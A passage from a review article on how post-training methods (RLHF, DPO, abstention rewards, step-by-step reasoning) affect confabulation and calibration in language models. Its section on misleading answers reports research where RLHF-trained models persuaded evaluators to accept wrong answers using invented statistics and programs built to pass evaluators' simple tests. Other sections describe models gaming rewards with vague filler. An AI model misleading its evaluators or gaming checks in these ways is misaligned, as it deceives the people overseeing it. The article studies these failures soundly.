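where *σ*(*z*) is 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), the same function that turned reward gaps into preferences. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the updates are largest for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

### Where truth enters

Neither formula contains a term for truth. A false answer loses probability only if raters notice that it is false and rate it lower for that reason. If they can't tell a real citation from an invented one and rate both equally, training leaves the relative odds of the two as they were in the starting model. If they prefer the invented one, perhaps because it looks more specific, training makes it more common.

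During InstructGPT's training, OpenAI also put helpfulness to the user first, and it asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Even if raters had firmly preferred truthful answers, the training signal would have been quite noisy. Raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and in a separate test, reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by raters whose data they had not been trained on.

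Comparisons also measure answers only relative to each other. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model. If a rater compares two false answers, training makes the less bad one more likely relative to the other. The comparison doesn't show whether "I don't know" would have been better than both, unless that reply was among the options.

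### What InstructGPT gained

The main evidence for a benefit comes from tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 made up information in 41% of these answers and InstructGPT in 21%. These tasks suit human feedback because a rater can check the answer against the text.

However, preference training may not deserve the credit. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that introduced the models, the company compared them with a version that had only the first step, supervised fine-tuning. These are the figures that OpenAI gave, combined across model sizes:

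| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content, tasks with a supplied text | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The post's figure for InstructGPT is a little lower than the paper's, but training the model to imitate human answers clearly removed most of the invented content. The version with preference training invented about twice as much as the version without it. Part of the initial drop may have occurred because the model learned to attempt the task. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 had instead produced a list of similar requests.

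On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the order is reversed, with preference training nearly doubling the score and supervised fine-tuning not helping. Ouyang and colleagues describe the gain as one in answers that were both truthful and informative, so the model didn't achieve it by declining to answer. When they also told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the InstructGPT models leaned towards truthful but uninformative replies, and GPT-3 did this less well. The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, was an exception to the overall gain, scoring slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

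### More convincing wrong answers

Raters can also reward a model for agreeing with them. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model adjusts its answer to fit a user's mistaken belief. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues that linked RLHF to higher rates of sycophancy. But the prompt in that work's human studies explicitly told the model to deceive people, so the studies couldn't show whether ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers by itself.

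Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a model based on Llama 2 7B to answer two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and give arguments for its answers. They tried two reward models for this task, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They also trained a model based on Deepseek-Coder-7B to write programs, and rewarded it when its programs passed the two simplest tests. This reward imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

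The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers to 250 questions per task, without telling them which model had produced each answer. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten, and the researchers paid them more for correct judgements. The table shows results before and after RLHF. "Wrong answers accepted" covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

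| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They were not trying less hard. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

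The original question-answering model and the RLHF version both invented evidence, but the original's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The RLHF version's arguments were more consistent. In an argument about open-access journals, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. RLHF also made programs harder to read and better at passing the simple tests that people write. One faulty program written after RLHF passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, whereas the original model's attempt passed 58.3% of the full set.

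The models were small, and three minutes is not long for a passage of that length. But giving people more time to judge during training would not necessarily solve the problem, because the people whose judgements shaped the task-specific reward had no time limit. The result is important for anyone who evaluates chatbots by asking users which answer they like, because approval rose in all three experiments with almost no gain in accuracy.

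### Calibration before and after post-training

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, and preference training often undoes this. OpenAI documented the effect of RLHF on calibration in its GPT-4 technical report. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, who cite that report, say that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves.

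Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest recent comparison, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, with more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. They asked each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the most common answer's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers were "Paris", for example, the confidence was 70%. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with under a billion parameters, but many of the post-trained versions were overconfident.

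Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version further trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits their theory. Supervised fine-tuning, like pretraining, scores a model on the probability it gave to the actual text, so correcting miscalibration improves the score, but a preference objective doesn't provide this incentive.

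A model can become worse calibrated in this sense while making fewer false statements. Suppose that, on a set of questions, a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and each answer is right as often as the model gives it. Its replies are then right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If training makes it always give the first answer, it will be right 60% of the time, but its repeated answers will all agree, which suggests complete certainty. Methods that detect confabulation from disagreement between repeated answers, such as semantic entropy, would no longer work on these questions.

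Training may not be the only cause of the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format, so they could not separate the effect of the format from that of the training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a 2026 finding that these models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The wording of a question also matters. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrasing than the base version.

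It is hard to tell how far these findings apply to the leading models of 2026. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Gemini 4 Argon can decline to answer mainly when it would have been wrong, which suggests that post-training can preserve or restore a useful signal of uncertainty.

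### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Some confabulation may originate before preference training, in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate answers written by people who know things it doesn't. Researchers had long suspected that this teaches the model to answer confidently without the knowledge to support its answers.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this question on PaLM 2, a Google model. They asked it each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if it never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them it got worse at questions it could answer before.

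The length of training made a large difference. A model fine-tuned only on unknown facts still got 95.6% of well-known test facts right when training stopped at the best point, after roughly five to ten passes through the data. After 50 passes it got 55.8% right, compared with 98.4% for a model trained equally long on well-known facts. Stopping early therefore avoids most of the harm, but human raters may prefer models trained for longer. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT for 16 passes in its supervised stage because raters preferred the results, even though the model had begun to overfit after one.

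*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studied how models respond to questions they can't answer. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia in three ways. When every training question came with its correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions came with "I don't know" instead, the model said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar. When the researchers assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model's refusals were unrelated to what it knew. The model had learned a default response to unfamiliar questions, which depended on the training examples.

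Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. When a correct answer earned 2 and either a wrong answer or an abstention earned −3, the model guessed. When abstaining earned zero instead, so that answering was worthwhile only above a 60% chance of being right, the model increasingly abstained on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues found that a reward model also defaults on unfamiliar material, giving the scores that were typical of unfamiliar examples in its training. It may therefore score made-up claims highly when it cannot check them.

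In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) question whether a learned habit of guessing explains Gekhman and colleagues' earlier result. They repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of up to eight billion parameters. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new ones. They then taught the model invented facts. Those about entities with realistic names, such as a city called Bergadena, damaged its knowledge of real cities like Milan, while even a million facts about entities named with random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42", did almost no damage. A general habit of guessing should have appeared in both cases, so the likelier cause is that new facts overwrite similar old ones.

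The two explanations probably describe different failures. Interference between facts accounts for errors on questions the model used to get right, and imitation accounts for how it responds to questions it could never answer. The first failure is largely fixable. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, much like the one in RLHF. The loss shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, the same method cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

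### Is the fault in the preference data?

Defenders of preference training can reply that the fault lies in the preferences, not the algorithm. Several experiments support them. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to seven instruction-tuned models. Standard DPO raised the share of answers with noticeable factual errors in five of them, for example from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B. It lowered the share in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, which both started above 40%. A version that used factuality labels to correct the preferences brought six of the seven below their starting rates. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, which probably makes the corrected version look better than it is.

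In a similar check, Wen and colleagues replaced the imitation of human judgement with a reward for correctness. The models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. Calibration also depends on what the reward measures. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) built preferences from the model's own confidence in its answers, which improved calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make a model overconfident, but a reward that takes no account of confidence does not train it to stay calibrated.

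However, training a model to prefer more accurate text can make it less accurate. In a pilot study for *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write short biographies and measured the share of claims that were correct. The pretrained model scored 39.1%, or 55.4% with access to retrieved documents. They then used DPO to make the model prefer the biographies written with documents to those written without them. This cut its score from 39.1% to 23.5% and raised the average number of errors per biography from 22.0 to 34.9. When they instead trained the pretrained model to prefer the more accurate of its own biographies written without documents, it scored 41.6%, slightly above its original score.

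The algorithm was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the data, but it was the truer examples that did harm. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the documents contained facts the model didn't know, and DPO trained it to write with the same level of detail without them. Good preference data must therefore be true and also match what the particular model knows. Human raters can't easily provide such data, because they see only the answer and can't tell whether the model had any basis for it.

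## Does rewarding truthfulness and abstention reduce confabulation?

Training that rewards correct answers and scores wrong answers below refusals reduces confabulation, often by more than half in experiments on small open models. Most of the reduction comes from models declining questions they would have got wrong, and much less comes from models answering more questions correctly. The number of correct answers the models lose depends heavily on the reward.

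### Making guessing unprofitable

Under ordinary accuracy grading, a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and declining earns none, so guessing never lowers the model's expected score. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still score an admission of ignorance below an answer with errors.

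They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, with each question. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). The average score for answering is then:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

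| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, a misprint that the *Nature* version corrects.) A grader can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving *t* points for declining to answer, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

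Telling a model the scoring rule is not enough to make it follow the rule well. When Kalai and colleagues added the rule to SimpleQA questions, four leading models of late 2025 declined to answer more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. A model also needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right, and training might improve that estimate.

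### From a scoring rule to a reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the rule with a threshold of 0.5 as a training reward: +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, using GRPO. This algorithm samples a group of answers to each question, then makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

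Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving two right answers, four wrong ones and two "I don't know"s. The average reward is −0.25, so the refusals, which score 0, are above average and become more likely. If four answers are right and two are wrong, the average is +0.25 and the refusals become less likely. Whether training encourages refusal therefore depends on what the particular model knows.

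Wei and colleagues also trained a version that gave −1 to both wrong answers and refusals, and it almost stopped declining to answer. On CRAG questions with retrieved documents, the Llama model trained this way got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong. The version with the three-valued reward, which scores refusals differently from wrong answers, got slightly fewer right (56.6%) but about half as many wrong (19.4%).

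### Knowing more or guessing less

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a reward that also works for longer answers. A response earns 1 if a second model finds no contradiction between it and a set of web documents, and 0 otherwise. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on prompts from real chatbot conversations. They tested short answers on PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, and GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

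The table shows how answers changed with training, as percentages of all questions. Percentages missing from a paper are calculated from its other figures.

| Study, model and test | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama, CRAG with documents | 48.8 → 56.6 | 43.5 → 19.4 | 7.7 → 24.0 |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama, CRAG without documents | 40.1 → 38.7 | 44.5 → 16.3 | 15.4 → 45.0 |
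| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 20.4 → 18.0 | 71.2 → 26.8 | 8.4 → 55.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 48.8 → 44.2 | 50.0 → 28.3 | 1.2 → 27.5 |

The Llama model got more questions right only when it had documents to read. The version that never declined improved even more in that setting, so the gain probably came from practice at extracting answers. Without documents, the model guessed less, and did so selectively, losing about 3% of its right answers and 63% of its wrong ones. Declining at random would have removed both in the same proportion.

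Chen and colleagues tested the model's knowledge directly by telling it to make its best guess at every question. Its PopQA accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, so training had barely changed what it knew. Wrong answers on PopQA fell by 44.4 percentage points, or 62%, though the abstract reports this as "44.4% fewer". The trained model was still wrong on 60% of the PopQA questions it chose to answer, compared with 78% before training.

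Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, object that teaching a model to say "I don't know" only conceals the problem. They argue that common facts crowd out rare ones during pretraining. When one model was asked what Yungay is the capital of, the correct answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th among its 50 most likely answers. To address this, they pair each true answer with five wrong answers that the model often gives to that type of question. They then combine DPO on these pairs with ordinary next-token training on the true answers.

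Accuracy on PopQA rose from 13.1% to 37.7% for the Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters, from 16.3% to 48.6% for the one with 8 billion, and from 19.4% to 63.4% for the one with 14 billion. In the smallest model, the full gain required both parts of the method, since DPO alone lowered accuracy to 9.7% and next-token training alone raised it only to 30.0%.

However, Liu and colleagues trained the models on the PopQA questions and answers, repeated three times, and describe no held-out questions. The experiment therefore shows that the method can teach listed facts, but it gives no evidence that the models confabulate less about anything else. It also didn't measure abstention. The smallest model still failed on 62% of the questions it had been trained on, and training lowered its score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, from 71.8 to 66.1. Teaching more facts helps people who need those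 answers, but no list will cover everything they ask, so a model still needs to be able to decline.

### Shorter answers, and vaguer ones

In a long answer, a model can avoid errors by leaving out doubtful details. Chen and colleagues found that biographies written by Qwen3-8B went from an average of 30.0 factual claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the lost claims were false. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares the quality of answers to general requests, the model's score fell only slightly, from 54.7 to 53.9.

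This outcome depended on more than the reward. Chen and colleagues' reward gives "I don't know" the same point as a right answer, which is equivalent to setting the threshold at 1, so a model could earn full marks by declining every question. The penalty for drifting from the original model, the KL term also used in RLHF, prevents this. When Chen and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the model earned its reward by writing very short, uninformative answers. They also stopped training if any of their tests of general ability fell by more than 10%, so some of the preserved usefulness comes from choosing when to stop.

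VeriScore, a reward based on the percentage of supported claims, was easier to exploit than the all-or-nothing reward. It reduced the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 40.6%, close to the 37.5% with the all-or-nothing reward, but the model's AlpacaEval score dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. The model had learned to add true but irrelevant statements and to replace specific details with safe generalities. This can't be detected from the percentage of false claims alone, so the number of correct claims matters too. Rewarding overall quality, as judged by a language model, slightly increased the share of false claims in long answers, to 65.4%.

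### How much abstention is too much?

How often a model should abstain depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Wei and colleagues varied the reward for declining while keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the reward for declining is *a*, answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *a*)/2. Their three settings give thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The table shows results for the Llama model on CRAG with documents, and the last two columns score each version with different penalties for a wrong answer.

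| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% removed 7.5 wrong answers per hundred questions, along with about one right answer. Raising it again to 75% removed only 3.6 more wrong answers, along with six more right ones. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero for declining gives the best balance, but they measure balance with a penalty of 1 for each error, the same penalty they used in training. If the penalty is 3, the version trained with a bonus for declining is the best of the three, and the standard version does worse than a program that declines every question.

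Over-abstention was most obvious on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. Without documents, the trained Qwen model declined to answer 91% of them. Its wrong answers fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, but its right answers also fell from 7.9% to 3.6%. Abstaining lost few right answers because the model could answer so few of these questions, but the trained model would have given a user almost no useful answers.

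Supervised training on "I don't know" labels gave a worse trade-off between right and wrong answers than the three-valued reward. In this method, R-Tuning, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the target answer to "I don't know" if none was right. Averaged over four tests without documents, Qwen trained this way got 11.3% wrong and 9.8% right. With the three-valued reward, it got 12.9% wrong and nearly twice as many right, at 18.6%.

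Fixed labels for which questions a model can't answer may be part of the problem. When Wei and colleagues added a bonus for declining questions that the model had failed before training, the Llama model made slightly more errors on CRAG with the bonus (21.9%) than without it (19.4%). They suggest that the labels go out of date as the model learns.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model trained with one penalty has one threshold built in, although a pharmacist and a quiz player would want different ones. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to give every answer together with a confidence, *q*, between 0 and 1. Users can then set their own threshold. The reward is:

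*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is:

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, *q*, equals the probability that its answer is right, *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

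Not every measure of calibration would work. With a logarithmic penalty, a model could score better by being wrong on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right scores −0.19 on average, even if the model reports its confidence perfectly, while a deliberately absurd answer given with zero confidence scores 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, two-thirds of which were missing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The model got 62.1% right, compared with 63.0% for one rewarded only for correctness. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 37 for the other model.

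The model still gave about 38 wrong answers per hundred questions, so this training didn't reduce false statements by itself. It gave users a better, though far from perfect, way to filter them. When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model gave the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time. The model rewarded only for correctness did so 50% of the time, no better than chance.

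### The judge behind the reward

All these methods need a way to judge whether an answer is true, which is fairly easy for short questions with known answers. When Wei and colleagues had three different language models grade the CRAG results, the Llama model's error rate varied little between graders, ranging from 42.9% to 45.3% before training and from 18.2% to 20.2% after.

Longer answers are harder to judge. Chen and colleagues' verifier looked only for contradictions with up to ten web pages collected in advance for each prompt, so it would not penalise an invented detail that none of the pages mentioned. They also discarded prompts with fewer than three pages, which probably removed many obscure topics, where models confabulate most. Still, the improvement held when a different model checked the biographies against separately retrieved text, so the trained model hadn't merely learned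 to exploit flaws in its original verifier.

The dependence on a judge is more worrying in F-DPO, a factuality-corrected version of DPO by Chaduvula and colleagues. If the preferred answer in a pair is false and the rejected one is true, F-DPO swaps them. For every pair with one true and one false answer, it also subtracts a margin, *λ*, from the model's measured progress towards the true answer, so training keeps pushing the model towards that answer after the push from standard DPO would have weakened.

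In Qwen3-8B, the share of answers with noticeable factual errors fell from 42.4% to 8.4%, compared with 30.2% under standard DPO. Most of the drop came from the margin, which alone reduced the rate to 15.0%, while swapping alone reduced it to 28.0%.

GPT-4o-mini, which supplied both the labels and the scores, judged more than factual accuracy. In one example, it gave a factuality score of 1 out of 10 to an answer that complied with a request to break an agency's encryption, on the grounds that the answer promoted illegal acts. It gave the trained model's refusal a 9. Some of the apparent gain in truthfulness may therefore come from refusing harmful requests, but Chaduvula and colleagues didn't count refusals, so we can't tell how much. However, GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample of answers (0.8).

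The improvement in Qwen3-8B also disappeared on AlpacaEval, a different set of prompts. The model's rate of noticeable errors rose from 1.7% to 3.0%, and its helpfulness score fell from 8.21 to 8.00. The original model may have had particular difficulty with the main test, where GPT-4o-mini rated 49% of its answers inadequate, compared with 4% on AlpacaEval.

TruthfulQA provides better evidence because it has an answer key. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions from 50.0% to 58.5%, while standard DPO lowered it to 47.2%. Multiple choice gives no credit for refusing or being vague, so this model did become more likely to favour true statements over common misconceptions.

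### Beyond the training questions

A model could learn to decline certain types of question without learning anything general about its own knowledge. On this point, the evidence for reinforcement learning is fairly encouraging. Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, but when their Llama model was given documents, its error rate also fell from 50.7% to 24.9% on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, and from 49.0% to 14.9% on HotpotQA. It also answered more questions correctly on both.

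Mathematics was a harder test of transfer, because the models had trained only on factual questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model got 83.0% right. After R-Tuning, it declined 91.3% and got only 2.4% right. With the three-valued reward, it got 84.6% right and declined just 2.7%. It answered 12.7% incorrectly, compared with 16.3% for the original model, a much smaller improvement than on factual questions.

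Calibration transferred to new datasets less well than abstention did. On six datasets outside its training, Damani and colleagues' model had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 21 percentage points, seven times its gap on HotpotQA. The model rewarded only for correctness had a gap of 46 points, up from 40 in the base model it started from. Accuracy was slightly higher with the confidence reward, at 56.2% against 53.9%.

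All five studies tested models on questions and claims about the outside world. None measured whether a model reported an action it had never taken or misdescribed how it had reached an answer. A reward based on a reference answer or a web search can't discourage such reports.

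## Does reasoning step by step reduce confabulation?

Reasoning step by step usually helps a language model recall facts it has stored and answer questions that need several steps or a careful check. It helps little with facts the model never stored. Training models to reason has had more varied effects. In 2025, several reasoning models confabulated more than comparable earlier models, but the reasoning version of GPT-5, released that August, made far fewer errors than its predecessor. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't have to increase confabulation, and the rewards used in training probably explain much of the rise.

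### Prompted and trained reasoning

A user can get a chain of thought from an ordinary model by adding an instruction such as "work through this step by step". The instruction changes only the text that the answer continues from, not the model's parameters or stored knowledge.

Developers train reasoning models on problems with known answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes several chains of thought for each problem, a program checks the final answers, and reinforcement learning makes the successful chains more likely. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a chain that contains a false statement but reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. This training changes the model's parameters, so it can also change how the model responds to questions it can't answer. Some developers instead fine-tune a smaller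 model to imitate chains written by a larger one, which is called distillation.

### What extra steps can and cannot do

Suppose a user asks how many years passed between the first Moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall. A model that answers at once has to recall both dates and subtract one from the other before it writes a number. If it writes "1969" and "1989" first, it then only has to subtract.

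Extra steps also let a model check a claim against other information it has learned. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a passage that linked Samsung's television service to the webOS operating system. With reasoning switched on, the model wrote that LG uses webOS and Samsung uses Tizen, and corrected its verdict on the passage.

Reasoning can reveal that a question lacks necessary information. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) gives an example in which somebody writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The original problem said that the numbers started at 1, which makes the erased number 7, but the researchers deleted that condition. One model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, which also fits the altered problem.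 Another worked through the algebra, found that both the first number and the count of numbers were unknown, and answered "I don't know".

No amount of reasoning lets a model work out a stranger's birthday if the date was missing from its training data. The model can rule out impossible dates such as 30 February, but it has no information that favours one of the remaining dates.

A model may also have stored a fact that it can't produce directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that in models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of such facts but only 5–15% of facts the models had not stored. Each question required only one fact, so breaking the problem into parts can't explain the gain.

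*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning helps models answer single-fact questions. The extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, and stating related facts can help it recall the one it needs. But when the model invented those related facts, its final answer was more likely to be false. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, cautions that this association doesn't isolate the effect of the invented fact. A model that knows a subject poorly could make both errors for that reason.

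### The same model with and without reasoning

The cleanest way to measure the effect of written step-by-step reasoning is to switch it on and off in the same model. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this with five Qwen3 models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The table gives percentages of all questions.

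| Qwen3 model | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 24.7 | 31.6 | 12.3 | 5.4 |
| 4B | 39.8 | 46.1 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| 8B | 52.2 | 56.4 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| 14B | 59.1 | 62.8 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| 32B | 61.2 | 65.1 | 10.2 | 6.3 |

Reasoning raised accuracy at every model size, by a net four to seven points, but many answers changed from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. One model correctly answered "Australia" without reasoning when asked which country administers Christmas Island. With reasoning, it confused the island with British territories and answered "the United Kingdom". When reasoning replaced a right answer with a wrong one, it often included phrases such as "But wait". Some answers would probably have changed anyway, because the models choose tokens partly at random, so the net gain is more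 informative than either kind of change alone. On SimpleQA, where the facts are more obscure, reasoning raised the 8B model's accuracy only from 4.2% to 5.0%.

Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to discourage harmful reasoning. For each question, they compared six answers written with reasoning and two written without it. Suppose both direct answers are right but only two of the six reasoned ones are. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, the reasoned answers average −0.33, while all eight average 0. A wrong reasoned answer therefore falls further below the average when the direct answers are included, and training discourages it more strongly. This method raised the 8B model's average accuracy on six factual tests from 27.6% to 29.6%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on reasoned answers reached 27.9%. In the 4B model, the benefit depended on choosing training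 questions where reasoning made a clear difference. Random questions brought almost no improvement.

The effect of reasoning also depends on the type of question. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 on questions about a world described in the prompt. When careful reading was enough to find the answer, extended thinking cut Sonnet's error rate from 2.8% to 1.1% and Opus's from 3.7% to 1.7%. When the models had to work out the consequences of events, extended thinking raised Sonnet's error rate from 19.7% to 24.0% and Opus's from 20.1% to 25.2%. The paper suggests this is because simulating events gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states, but it did not test this explanation directly.

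Longer reasoning does not reliably increase either accuracy or confabulation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models without access to outside sources and found that, for most of them, longer thinking did not consistently improve accuracy. *PhantomBench* (2026) found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in non-reasoning ones, but GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort. At medium and high effort, its reasoning often exceeded the length limit, so unfinished answers may have affected that comparison. Still, the result suggests that longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the higher hallucination rates in reasoning models.

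### How errors spread along a chain

Once a false claim enters a chain of reasoning, later steps can build on it. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, studied this with questions about Requests for Comments, the documents that specify internet protocols, so that they could check each claim against the documents. Some questions were accurate but concerned material the models had apparently failed to learn, while others contained planted errors. They sampled several answers to each question and kept the questions whose answers agreed.

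The models consistently gave false answers to 484 of 863 questions with planted errors and consistently rejected the error in only 92. Even in the reasoning chains behind the false answers, they corrected or rejected 74% of the planted claims. But they also produced about five false claims of their own per chain and went on to use 56% of these. In some cases a model noticed the planted error, then invented further facts that made the question's premise seem reasonable.

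Lu and colleagues describe how the model's confidence in a claim changes when it revisits the claim:

change in confidence = *α* × support from the preceding step + (1 − *α*) × fit with the user's question

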